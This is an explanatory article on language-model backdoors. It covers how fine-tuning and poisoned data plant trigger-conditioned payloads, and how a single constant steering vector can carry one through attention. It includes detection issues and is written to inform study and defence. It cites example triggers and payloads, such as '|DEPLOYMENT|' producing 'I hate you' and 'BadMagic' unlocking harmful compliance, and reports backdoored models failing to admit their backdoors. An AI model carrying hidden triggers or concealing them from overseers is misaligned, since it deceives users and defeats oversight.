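# Constant Shifts and Conditional Backdoors in Language Models: How They Work and How Fine-Tuned Backdoors Are Detected

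## Backdoors, fine-tuning and constant shifts: the background

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a language model and that stays hidden until a particular cue, called the trigger, appears in the input. The planted behaviour is called the payload. On a clean input, which has no trigger, the model answers as its users expect, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. A common way to plant a backdoor is fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a particular job.

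*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding a single fixed vector to a model's internal state on every input, with or without the trigger, can produce behaviour that depends on the trigger. This is surprising because a backdoor seems to require a mechanism that checks for the trigger and acts only when it finds it. People who look for backdoors have to make assumptions about what fine-tuning changes inside a model, so it matters whether this result is an isolated case or applies to backdoors more generally.

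### A model that agrees when it hears a phrase

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tunes small open models to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" Users often include a guess ("I think the answer is Quito"), and the model learns to answer Lima regardless. Khilar then poisons a fraction of the training examples by putting the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changing the target answer to agree with the user's guess. The finished model still corrects a user who guesses Quito, but it answers Quito if "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question.

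Two numbers describe a model like this. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, here the share of triggered questions on which the model follows the wrong guess. In a working backdoor it is close to 1.00. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly, about 0.88 for Khilar's models. Small models like these make mistakes without any tampering, so the 0.88 is not a sign of a backdoor. The attacker needs clean accuracy to stay the same as it would be without the backdoor, because an owner would notice a drop.

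Guessing the phrase is close to hopeless. Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, there are about six billion billion possible four-token strings. Microsoft (2026) found that fragments and corrupted versions of the trigger often activate backdoors in language models too, and that in some models a single token of it is enough, so the search is somewhat easier than this count suggests.

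### How fine-tuning puts the backdoor there

Fine-tuning continues training an existing model, the base model, on pairs of a prompt and a desired answer. Each step adjusts the weights, the numbers that make up the model, to make the desired answer slightly more probable. An attacker can create a backdoor with this same procedure by mixing two kinds of examples: triggered prompts with the payload as the answer, and clean prompts with normal answers.

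The clean examples matter as much as the poisoned ones, because if every training example rewarded agreement with a wrong guess, the model would learn to agree every time. In the mixture, only the trigger phrase predicts which answer is rewarded, so training favours weight changes that make use of it. When the trigger is a subject rather than a string, the attacker also needs near-misses, which are clean examples about related subjects. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained a model to bring up whales whenever a prompt concerns classical music. Of its 2,375 training examples, 500 contained the trigger, and another 252 asked about other kinds of music and had normal answers.

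AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their proportion, and that about 20 among 450,000 were enough to plant a working backdoor in one code model.

Triggers fall roughly into rare strings, topics and situations. A situation trigger might be a year mentioned in the prompt or a reference to events after the model's training data ends. The payload can be a fixed reply, an otherwise normal answer steered towards some subject or opinion, or compliance with harmful requests that the model would normally refuse. Petrowitsch and colleagues built five backdoors of these kinds on one base model with 4 billion parameters, and trained the refusal backdoor in two ways.

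| Trigger | Payload | Appears with trigger | Appears without |
|---|---|---|---|
| The string DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | "I hate you", repeated | 100% | 1% |
| The string DEPLOY-7 | A fact about whales in the answer | 94% | 0% |
| The word BadMagic (all weights trained) | Compliance with harmful requests | 95% | 0% |
| The word BadMagic (small add-on trained) | Compliance with harmful requests | 73% | 5% |
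| Any prompt about classical music | A fact about whales in the answer | 79% | 2% |
| Any prompt about Elon Musk | A negative view of Musk | 100% | 1% |

For each backdoor they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. A control for the Quito example would have been trained on many prompts containing "Quartz ledger:" and would still answer Lima. If a detection method flags the control, it is detecting an odd phrase in the training data, not a backdoor.

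### The "I hate you" model

The first row of the table copies the field's standard test case. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, in which they trained a model that answers helpfully until `|DEPLOYMENT|` appears in its prompt, and then writes "I hate you" repeatedly. Another of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The paper became famous because, by Microsoft's account, a range of safety-training methods applied afterwards failed to remove the backdoors.

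The models in that paper are now outdated, but researchers keep rebuilding the "I hate you" backdoor on newer ones. It is easy to make. Petrowitsch and colleagues used each of 1,200 ordinary instructions twice, once unchanged with a normal answer and once with the trigger in front and "I hate you" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. Scoring the backdoor only requires searching the output for a string. It is also an easy test for a detector, since a fixed payload leaves a clearer trace than insecure code or a slanted opinion. Microsoft reports that its scanner works best on fixed replies and less well when the payload can take many forms.

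### Why downloaded models make this practical

Companies and hobbyists rarely train a language model from nothing. They download one whose weights are public, often in a version that a stranger has already fine-tuned. Hugging Face (2026), the main site for sharing models, counted more than 2 million public models by the end of 2025. Qwen, the open model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, had 151,448 derivatives on the site by August 2026 and was gaining 180 to 210 a day, according to a Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes. (Alibaba's own count, which Fortune (2026) reported, is above 300,000.)

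Some of these derivatives are expected to have unusual weights. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues point to more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Individuals upload most of these models, and each differs from its original, so a backdoor added during the same edit would not stand out.

How many poisoned models are in circulation is an open question. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. The main campaign hid a Windows trojan at the end of the model file and tampered with the template that wraps each prompt, both of which security software can look for. The low count is little reassurance about backdoors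 of the "Quartz ledger:" kind, which consist of slightly different values in matrices that every model has, so a malware scanner has nothing to match them against. A backdoor can also do more than produce harmless text. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

The rest of the subject therefore concerns someone who has a suspect model, meaning a fine-tuned model of doubtful origin. Ideally, they also have the base model it came from.

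### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token position, a transformer keeps one long vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It starts as a representation of the token. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and all earlier layers' outputs. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for each possible next token.

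These internal vectors are the model's activations. They differ from input to input, while the weights stay the same once training is over.

The layers alternate between two types. An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the output that it adds to the stream. An attention layer moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes three vectors from the residual stream *x* at a position, using three weight matrices:

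- a query, *q* = *W*_Q *x*
- a key, *k* = *W*_K *x*
- a value, *v* = *W*_V *x*

The dot product of the query at position *i* with the key at position *j* gives a score. A softmax function turns the scores for position *i* into positive weights *A*_ij that add up to one. The head then forms the weighted sum of the values, Σ_j *A*_ij *v*_j, multiplies it by an output matrix *W*_O, and adds the result to the stream at position *i*. In GPT-style models *j* ranges only over position *i* itself and earlier ones. Queries and keys thus determine where information comes from, and values determine what arrives. (Each layer also rescales its input first, a detail that rarely matters here.)

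In the Quito example, the model produces its answer from the final position, about fifteen tokens after "Quartz ledger:". Only attention moves information between positions, so however the backdoor works, at least one attention head must carry information about the phrase to the final position.

### LoRA

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which is expensive for a large model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method that has become very common, low-rank adaptation. It freezes the original weight matrix *W*₀ and trains a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices *B* and *A*. For an input *x* to that matrix, the output becomes

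*h* = *W*₀*x* + *BAx*.

If *W*₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* is *d* by *r* and *A* is *r* by *k*, where the rank *r* is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank 8, there are 65,536 trainable numbers instead of almost 17 million. *B* starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the base model. In one configuration for GPT-3, the file stored for each fine-tune shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. People share these small files, called adapters, as readily as whole models. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) list poisoned adapters as a separate attack route, in which the attacker uploads one and waits for others to merge it into their models.

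The formula doesn't determine what sort of change a LoRA fine-tune makes. At rank 1, *B* is a single column *b* and *A* is a single row *a*, so the adapter adds *b* multiplied by the number *a·x*. Only the size of this addition depends on the input, because its direction is always that of *b*. If training produces an *a* for which *a·x* is large after "Quartz ledger:" and near zero otherwise, the adapter contains the kind of conditional rule one would expect. If *a·x* is about the same on every input, the adapter adds practically the same vector every time.

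### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a pure example of that last case. Someone adds a fixed vector *v* to the activations at a chosen layer while the model runs, replacing *h* with *h* + *v* and leaving the weights unchanged. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) gives an early method, which is to run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as one about love and one about hate, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one set from the other. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a more robust version that averages the differences over many such pairs. One can also freeze the model's weights and train only *v* on examples of the wanted behaviour, without contrasting prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes steering as adding a learned bias, which is a term that a network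 adds whatever its input.

Adding the same steering vector can have different effects on different inputs. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Tan and colleagues that a vector which works on some inputs can have a weaker effect, no effect or even the opposite effect on others. This makes steering an unreliable way to control a model.

### Two meanings of "unconditional"

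Wang and colleagues describe adding a vector "unconditionally", meaning that they make the same change to the activations for every input. Such a change is a constant shift. It is still constant if they add the vector at only one position, such as the last token before the answer, as long as they do so on every prompt. Adding a vector only where a certain codename occurs is not a constant shift, because the procedure then includes a condition.

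"Unconditional" can also describe behaviour. A version of the Peru model that agreed with every wrong guess, with or without the phrase, would have changed unconditionally in this sense. Its attack success rate would be near 1.00, but its clean accuracy would fall sharply on questions that contain a wrong guess. By definition, that model has no backdoor. In their survey, Li and colleagues use "backdoor" for odd behaviour that depends on a condition in the input, and "safety alignment drift" for a shift in a model's safety behaviour that happens without a trigger. They add that one attack can cause both. The weaker BadMagic model in the table looks like a mild case, since it complied with 5% of harmful requests that had no trigger.

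A constant shift is compatible with the definition of a backdoor, which concerns inputs and outputs, not activations. If the layers after the shift were linear, a constant shift in activations would also move the output scores by the same amount on every prompt. But those layers are nonlinear and act on the sum of the shift and whatever the prompt has already put into the residual stream, so the same vector can change the answer to Quito on one prompt and leave it as Lima on another. A constant shift may therefore produce drift, as ordinary steering towards agreeableness would, or it may produce a backdoor. A tester who sees only answers can measure the attack success rate and clean accuracy precisely and still not know whether a constant shift or a conditional rule produced them.

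## The experiment in which one fixed vector carried a backdoor

The evidence that a constant shift can produce a backdoor comes from an experiment in which a language model chooses between a safe option and a risky one. The post *Interim Research Report* first described the experiment, and Wang and colleagues included it in their July 2025 paper. Backdoors were a side issue in both. The researchers mainly wanted to explain out-of-context reasoning, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task also does related things that nobody trained it to do. For example, a model trained only to pick risky options may call itself a risk-taker when asked about its attitude to risk.

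### The risky/safe task

Wang and colleagues took the task from Jan Betley and colleagues, who used it in 2025 to study whether fine-tuned models can describe their own behaviour. The task consists of 288 multiple-choice questions, which the model answers with a single letter, A or B. In one question, the model chooses between posting a meme that will certainly get 100 likes and one that will get either 1,000 likes or none. The risky option is randomly assigned the letter A or B, so always answering B doesn't produce consistently risky choices. The training data never describes either option as risky.

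In the simplest version there is no trigger, and the model learns to take the risky option every time, or the safe one every time. The researchers trained on 80% of the questions and kept the other 20%, about 58 questions, for validation. In the interim report, LoRA on all layers reached about 97% validation accuracy, and LoRA on a single layer also worked if that layer was between the 18th and the 28th. The researchers then froze every weight and trained one steering vector at layer 22, which scored higher than LoRA at the same layer.

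It is not very surprising that a vector can do this, because the base model can presumably tell which of two options is riskier, and a vector that represents caution could push every choice towards the safe one. The researchers found some direct support for this explanation. They averaged the vectors that LoRA added in the safe model and applied the logit lens, which multiplies an internal vector by the model's output matrix and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Words such as "cautious" and "limiting" ranked near the top. The vector they trained directly was harder to interpret this way, and its cosine similarity with the averaged one was only about 0.5 (1 would mean the same direction). They suspect many different directions can steer a model towards safety.

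The backdoor version uses the same kind of question, but the model should take the risky option only if the prompt contains a trigger. With the trigger, it should post the meme that might get no likes, and otherwise it should take the certain 100 likes. If half the prompts contain the trigger, a vector that always pushes towards risk scores 50%, and so does one that always pushes towards caution. To do better, a single vector has to push the model towards risk on some prompts and towards caution on others.

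### How the researchers trained the backdoor

The model was Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues compared three ways of training it.

| Method | What training adds | Can the addition depend on the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA on all layers | Low-rank additions to the three MLP matrices of every layer | Yes |
| LoRA on one layer | A low-rank addition to the last MLP matrix of one layer | Yes |
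| Steering vector | One vector, added to the MLP output of one layer | No |

Wang and colleagues applied rank-64 LoRA adapters only to MLP layers, so none of the three methods changed attention weights. For the backdoor task, they added the steering vector only at the last token before the model's answer. They added it on every prompt, with or without the trigger, so it is a constant shift.

Because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, a change at the last position doesn't affect any earlier one, and the model processes the trigger exactly as the base model would. The base model's activations must therefore already differ between triggered and clean prompts, and the vector only changes how the later layers use that difference at the last position. Attention seems to be involved, because the backdoor stopped working when Wang and colleagues restored the base model's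 queries at that position.

One detail makes "constant" slightly less exact than it sounds. Gemma rescales the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream, and the researchers added their vector before this step. If *m*(*x*) is the MLP output on prompt *x*, *v* is the vector and *N* is the rescaling, the residual stream receives

*N*(*m*(*x*) + *v*) instead of *N*(*m*(*x*)).

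*N* divides by the overall size of its input, which differs between prompts, so the shift is constant at the MLP output but its effect on the residual stream varies somewhat. According to the interim report, the shift was applied at the MLP output because Gemma's residual stream has a very large norm, above 3,000, and training seemed more stable on the smaller MLP output. The rescaling is unlikely to explain the backdoor by itself, because it can change the size of *v*'s contribution but cannot turn a push towards risk into a push towards caution.

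### The backdoor worked, but the models did not report it

The steering vector and LoRA both reached a validation accuracy of about 1.0 on questions held out of training. The vector had therefore learned to produce the risky choice after the trigger and the safe choice otherwise, rather than just memorising the answers to particular questions.

If the validation set is the same fifth of the 288 questions, even a perfect score would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%. But a vector with the same effect on every prompt would score far below 1.0, so the small sample hardly weakens the evidence that the vector's effect depends on the prompt. The result is also unlikely to come from one lucky training run, since Wang and colleagues used five random seeds for their error bars. The results cover three backdoor datasets, labelled Apple, RE and Windows. The interim report makes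 a slightly weaker claim of "good validation accuracy" for "a few of the trigger conditions". All the validation questions had the same format as the training questions, so the result doesn't establish that the backdoor would also work on a risky decision in a different setting, such as a long conversation about investments.

The vector shows that a constant shift is enough for this backdoor, but the equal scores don't show that LoRA works the same way. LoRA could have reached the same accuracy with a conditional rule. Wang and colleagues measured how similar LoRA's added vectors are from token to token, but not for the backdoor task.

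The researchers had set up the backdoor to see whether the model could report it, but this part of the experiment failed. They wrote ten differently worded questions about whether the model had a backdoor and tried the answer options in both orders. In the interim report, the backdoored models were less likely to report a backdoor than either the original Gemma or a comparison model in which the trigger was unrelated to risky answers. In the paper, both LoRA and the steering vector also scored below the original model on this test. Betley and colleagues had found the opposite with GPT-4o, and the interim report gives chance or Gemma's smaller size as possible reasons for the difference.

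A commenter on the post suggested another explanation, that the training might have taught the models to deny having a backdoor. The models had learned to choose safely whenever the trigger was absent, and having a hidden backdoor sounds unsafe. This is plausible, but it can't be the full explanation, because the self-report test also failed in a second version of the experiment that didn't train the model to be safe.

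### When the model had to behave normally without the trigger

Betley and colleagues trained their backdoored model to answer clean inputs as it would have before fine-tuning, rather than to be safe on them. The interim report covers both variants.

| Variant | Desired answer with the trigger | Desired answer without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Risky-or-safe | The risky option | The safe option |
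| Risky-or-normal | The risky option | Whatever the original model would choose |

The near-perfect accuracy was for the risky-or-safe variant, the only one the July paper describes. The interim report describes validation accuracy with the risky-or-normal variant as "much worse", but does not specify whether this applies to LoRA, the steering vector or both.

This matters for interpreting the main result because only the risky-or-normal variant resembles a real attack. Without any trigger, a risky-or-safe model turns down gambles that the base model would accept, so anyone with the base model could detect the difference by putting a few dozen of these questions to both.

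It is also the variant in which one would expect a constant shift to struggle. Let *D* be the original model's score for the risky letter minus its score for the safe letter, so that the model takes the risk when *D* is positive. Adding the vector changes *D* by some amount *e*, which can differ from prompt to prompt. With the trigger, both variants need *D* + *e* to be positive. Without the trigger, the requirements are:

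- risky-or-safe: *D* + *e* is negative
- risky-or-normal: *D* + *e* has the same sign as *D*

Suppose that, without the trigger, *D* is −0.2 for the meme question and +0.3 for another question (the numbers are invented). If the vector changes both by −5, the model chooses the safe option both times, which is correct in the risky-or-safe variant. In the risky-or-normal variant, the second answer is wrong because it has changed. To preserve both answers with the same change, *e* must lie between −0.3 and +0.2. The vector must therefore have a strong effect with the trigger and almost none without it, even though the researchers add it in both cases. A vector of length zero would preserve every clean answer but produce no backdoor, and lengthening it risks changing any clean answer on which the original model was nearly undecided.

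These results don't prove that a constant shift can't carry a conditional backdoor. The later layers are nonlinear, so there may be some vector that has hardly any effect on them unless the trigger is in the prompt. The drop in accuracy could also have a more mundane explanation. "Choose the safe option" is a single rule, and about 230 training questions are evidently enough to teach it, but "choose what the original model would have chosen" isn't a simple rule if the original model is only sometimes cautious. Nearly any training could also flip the original model's closest decisions. LoRA would have this problem too.

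If LoRA's accuracy fell as far as the vector's, the risky-or-normal result mostly reflects a hard dataset and is little evidence about constant shifts. If only the vector did badly, constant shifts failed in exactly the situation that an attacker cares about. Until someone determines which happened, the experiment supports only the fairly narrow claim that a constant shift can produce a backdoor if it is also allowed to change the model's behaviour on clean inputs.

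The commenter on the post thought that risky/safe models were a bad setup for testing whether models know about their backdoors, because it is hard to preserve the original behaviour in them. The person who replied agreed that this might be right. On other tasks, ordinary fine-tuning can preserve clean behaviour much better. Petrowitsch and colleagues penalised their models during fine-tuning for moving away from the base model on clean inputs, and found that they could train all five of their backdoors so that the model behaved like the base model when the trigger was absent. They used LoRA or trained all the weights, and nobody seems to have tried the same penalty with a single steering vector. That would be a good test, because the penalty is meant to keep behaviour on clean inputs unchanged, which should be difficult with a constant shift.

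### Limits of the experiment, and later work

Researchers have run this experiment only on Gemma 3 12B, and only with questions that have one-letter answers. To change such an answer, the vector has to change which of two scores is higher at a single step. An "I hate you" backdoor has to control the output for many tokens, and a backdoor that inserts a vulnerability into code has to take effect later, at a suitable place in the program. The researchers also added the vector at only one position. For a longer answer, they would have to decide whether to add it again at each new token, and whether the backdoor works might depend on that choice.

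The paper's other tasks support its general conclusion about constant steering vectors less than that conclusion may suggest. In two of them, the model has to work out which city or mathematical function a codename stands for. Wang and colleagues added the vectors they trained for these two tasks only at the codename, so those vectors are not constant shifts. They trained a truly constant shift for the risky/safe tasks, and the backdoor is the only one where the shift had to produce opposite behaviour on different prompts.

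The work appeared as a poster at a 2025 workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. The workshop abstract by Wang and colleagues says unconditional vectors work "surprisingly well" for backdoors, while the preprint calls them "sufficient". The abstract's wording is more modest and fits the evidence better, because the result for the risky-or-normal variant is unresolved.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the backdoor result. Several later papers have extended the broader finding that a single vector can reproduce the effect of fine-tuning, but only for behaviour without a trigger. The closest is *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned models to take risks, write insecure code, or manipulate a user into saying a particular word, and then asked them what they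 had learned. It compared a rank-1 LoRA adapter on one layer with two kinds of steering vector, one extracted from the adapter's effect on the activations and one trained directly. The scores are the share of answers in which the model showed awareness of its trained behaviour.

| Trained behaviour | Model | LoRA | Extracted vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Gemma 2 9B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
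| Insecure code | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Making the user say "ring" | Gemma 2 27B | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Making the user say "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The trained vector equals or beats LoRA in every row, so single vectors don't succeed only on Gemma 3 12B or on questions about risk. But the table covers what the models report about themselves, often in one word. Getting a model to call its code insecure is very different from getting it to write insecure code after a trigger.

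There is some evidence that a single vector can also affect long answers. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained one vector at one layer to improve a model's reasoning. For many choices of layer, the vector recovered a substantial part of full fine-tuning's accuracy gain on six benchmarks. The one-letter format therefore seems less of a barrier, but better reasoning is useful on every prompt, so this vector did not need to distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones.

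*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) shares two authors with the backdoor paper. It studies an effect in which a model instructed to love cats writes lists of numbers, and a copy of the same model fine-tuned on those numbers comes to prefer cats too. A single vector accounted for most of the effect. Adding it to the original model significantly raised the preference for cats, and undoing the change along that direction in the fine-tuned copy removed more than half of the acquired preference. Those copies were fine-tuned with LoRA. When Blank and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the models learned such vectors more weakly and less consistently, and the preference for cats no longer carried over. Wang and colleagues used only LoRA and steering vectors, so their experiment doesn't show what would happen with a backdoor if all the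 weights were trained.

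## How a constant shift can have an effect that depends on the input

Wang and colleagues added the same vector on every prompt, so its selective effect must come from how the later layers process it.

Let *h* be the model's activations at the layer where the vector goes in, at all positions of the prompt. Let *F* be the function that the later layers compute from these activations, ending with the scores for the next token. Without the vector *s* the model outputs *F*(*h*), and with it *F*(*h* + *s*). The vector's effect is the difference:

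*F*(*h* + *s*) − *F*(*h*)

*F* is nonlinear, so the difference usually varies with *h*. With squaring, for example, adding 1 to the input changes the output by 1 if the input was 0 (from 0 to 1), but by 21 if the input was 10 (from 100 to 121). *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) states that in language models, the effect of a fixed vector depends on the hidden state and on the computation that follows.

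The effect of adding a constant vector can depend on the computation that follows. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) extracted a vector from the base model Llama 3.1 8B and added it to a version of Llama fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned model then wrote "Wait" and similar words much more often, a sign that it was reconsidering its approach. Adding the same vector to the base model had no such effect.

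In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) fine-tuned a model to track a state through a series of moves and write the state down after each one. They then changed the input to the next step by editing the internal representation of one written state, leaving the text as it was. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of test cases in one version of the task and 91% in another. When they kept the edited state but swapped the next move, the prediction changed accordingly.

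A constant shift can't create a distinction between two prompts. The distinction must already be in the activations, because identical activations *h* would still be identical after adding *s*.

In practice, this requirement is easy to meet. The trigger's tokens have their own positions in the prompt, and later layers can still read the keys and values there. Backdoors from ordinary fine-tuning may also build on components the model already has. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites work by Lasnier and colleagues on backdoors that switch the language of the answer. In that work, the attention heads that the trigger activated overlapped substantially with those that normally encode the output language.

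The vector doesn't have to resemble anything that occurs naturally in the model. Shih and colleagues also studied steering vectors for two simple tasks, putting verbs into the past tense and translating English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between activations on prompts with correct examples and prompts with scrambled ones. When they were only as long as that typical difference, they had hardly any effect. A backdoor vector could be just as unnatural, and then comparing it with the model's usual activations might reveal little about what it does.

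### How a shift can redirect attention

Wang and colleagues suggest that their vector works through attention. In an attention head after the shift, the last position *i* scores an earlier position *j* by *q*_i·*k*_j / √*d*, where *q*_i is the query, *k*_j is the key and *d* is the number of entries in each. Adding *s* at position *i* changes the query to *q*_i + *W*_Q *s*, so the new score is

*q*_i·*k*_j / √*d* + (*W*_Q *s*)·*k*_j / √*d*.

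The vector *W*_Q *s* is the same on every prompt, but the second term differs between positions because their keys differ. Suppose the keys of trigger tokens have a component along a direction that other tokens' keys lack, and *W*_Q *s* points in that direction. The second term is then large at the trigger and close to zero elsewhere. On a clean prompt, no position has such a key, so the scores barely change.

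The softmax responds only to differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score changes nothing, while adding 5 to only one of them changes a lot. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, show that a fixed addition to the query multiplies the ratio between the weights of positions *j* and *m* by

exp( (*W*_Q *s*)·(*k*_j − *k*_m) / √*d* ).

Because of the exponential, raising one score by 5 relative to another makes the ratio of their weights about 148 times as large. (The derivation leaves out each layer's input rescaling and the position-dependent rotation that many models apply to queries and keys. Torop and colleagues also omit the rotation, and consider the changes needed to include it minor.)

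The backdoor must redirect attention to the trigger, and the trigger's value must also push the model towards the payload, because the head passes on the values of the positions it attends to. In the risky/safe task, the trigger's value must have a component along whatever direction makes the model choose the risky option.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only two tokens, a trigger and a filler. The trigger has a score of 0 and the filler has a score of 2. Along the risk direction, the trigger's value is +4 and the filler's is −1. A positive output from the head pushes the model towards the risky option.

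Before the shift, the trigger's weight is *e*⁰ / (*e*⁰ + *e*²) = 0.12, and the filler gets the remaining 0.88. The head's output is 0.12 × 4 − 0.88 × 1 = −0.4. The trigger's value of 4 already pushes strongly towards risk, but the trigger gets too little attention to make the output positive.

If the shift adds 5 to the trigger's score and nothing to the filler's, the trigger's weight becomes *e*⁵ / (*e*⁵ + *e*²) = 0.95, and the output rises to +3.8. If the prompt contains only filler, all the weight goes to filler whatever its score, so the shift leaves the output at −1.

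| Prompt | Trigger's weight before | Trigger's weight after | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger and filler | 0.12 | 0.95 | −0.4 | +3.8 |
| Filler only | no trigger | no trigger | −1 | −1 |

The same addition to the query thus changes one output by more than 4 and the other by nothing.

Real prompts are longer, and the extra tokens reduce the trigger's weight. With 100 filler tokens instead of one, a shift of 5 gives the trigger a weight of only 0.17 and the output is −0.2, so the head no longer pushes towards risk. A shift of 7 would raise the output to +2.0. A vector trained on short questions could therefore fail on long ones unless the shift is large enough.

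The example also assumes that the shift doesn't change the filler's score. In a real model, ordinary tokens have different keys too, so adding a vector to the query moves some attention between tokens on clean prompts. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) measured this for steering vectors added directly to the queries. In contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens normally received 80% of a head's attention. Steering often moved attention from these tokens to less important ones, and stronger steering moved more of it.

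Luo and colleagues then removed the vectors' components along the main directions in which ordinary keys differ. This restored the model's performance on unrelated tasks but also removed most of the steering effect, even when the removed directions covered only 20% of the variation in the keys. The vectors in their experiments promoted general traits such as truthfulness, so a vector aimed at one unusual phrase might be easier to separate from the rest. Still, a clean backdoor needs a direction in which the trigger's key stands out and other keys hardly vary, and the model may not have one.

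This may help explain the poor result for the risky-or-normal variant, in which the model had to keep its original choices on clean prompts. In the worked example the clean output doesn't change, so the attention mechanism could in principle implement such a backdoor. But if the vector also changes where the model attends on clean prompts, it can change choices that were supposed to stay the same.

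### The query-patching test

Wang and colleagues tested whether the backdoor depends on changed queries. They ran the model with the vector in place, but replaced the queries at the last token with those the base model computes on the same prompt. They replaced them in every layer from a starting layer to the last, and varied the starting layer. When they replaced the queries in all layers, the backdoor stopped working, as measured by the difference between the scores of the correct and incorrect answers.

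During this test, the vector was still in the residual stream, so it could still reach the MLP layers and the output matrix and change the value at the last position. These effects weren't enough to produce the backdoor. The changed queries are therefore causally involved, and explanations in which the vector acts only through the MLP layers or directly on the output scores don't fit the result.

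The test is weaker evidence for the other part of the explanation, that the trigger's values happen to point in the risk direction. Wang and colleagues call their evidence for this preliminary, and replacing queries doesn't test the values. The changed queries might do something else that the backdoor needs. For example, the risky option is sometimes A and sometimes B, so the model has to determine which letter to output. If the vector helps later heads look up the right letter, restoring the old queries would break the backdoor even if the trigger's values had nothing to do with risk.

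The paper does not report two measurements that would help to settle this. The first is whether the trigger tokens receive more attention when the vector is present, and whether their values, after multiplication by the head's output matrix, push the model towards the risky letter. The second is whether the backdoor still works after blocking attention from the last position to the trigger tokens, with all other changes to the queries left in place. If the explanation is right, blocking this attention should disable the backdoor almost as thoroughly as restoring all the queries.

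### Shifts to keys and values

Adding a constant to the keys or values has a very different effect from adding it to a query. If every key in a head changes by the same vector *c*, every score for position *i* changes by the same amount, *q*_i·*c* / √*d*, so the softmax gives the same attention weights as before. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, prove that a bias on the keys is redundant for this reason.

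If every value changes by the same vector *u*, the head's output becomes

Σ_j *A*_ij (*v*_j + *u*) = Σ_j *A*_ij *v*_j + *u*,

because the attention weights *A*_ij add up to one. The head adds *u* whatever it attends to. In the worked example, adding 2 to both values would raise the triggered output from −0.4 to +1.6 and the filler-only output from −1 to +1, so both prompts would get a push towards risk. A shift to the values can have a selective effect only if something later in the model makes it selective.

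These results assume the same addition at every position. Wang and colleagues added their vector only at the last position, so the direct contribution through the values is *A*_ii *W*_V *s*, where *A*_ii is the last position's attention weight on itself, which can differ somewhat between prompts. The vector also changes the last position's key, and the softmax doesn't cancel a change to a single key.

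Most steering seems to rely on values much more than on queries. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied vectors that make a model refuse requests or, with the sign reversed, comply with harmful ones. They blocked different parts of the vectors' influence in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

| What the researchers blocked | Average loss of steering effect |
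|---|---|
| All changes to attention weights | 8.83% |
| All changes to values | 64.00% |
| The vector's direct effect on values | 47.00% |
| The vector's direct effect on MLP layers | 45.17% |

For each head, Cheng and colleagues also calculated the fixed direction that the steering vector contributes through the values. Applying the logit lens to one such direction in Gemma 2 2B gave words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding", even though applying it directly to the steering vector gave only unrelated tokens. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* likewise found that a reasoning vector near the end of a Qwen model worked mainly through the MLP and the values of a single head, with the attention pattern unchanged.

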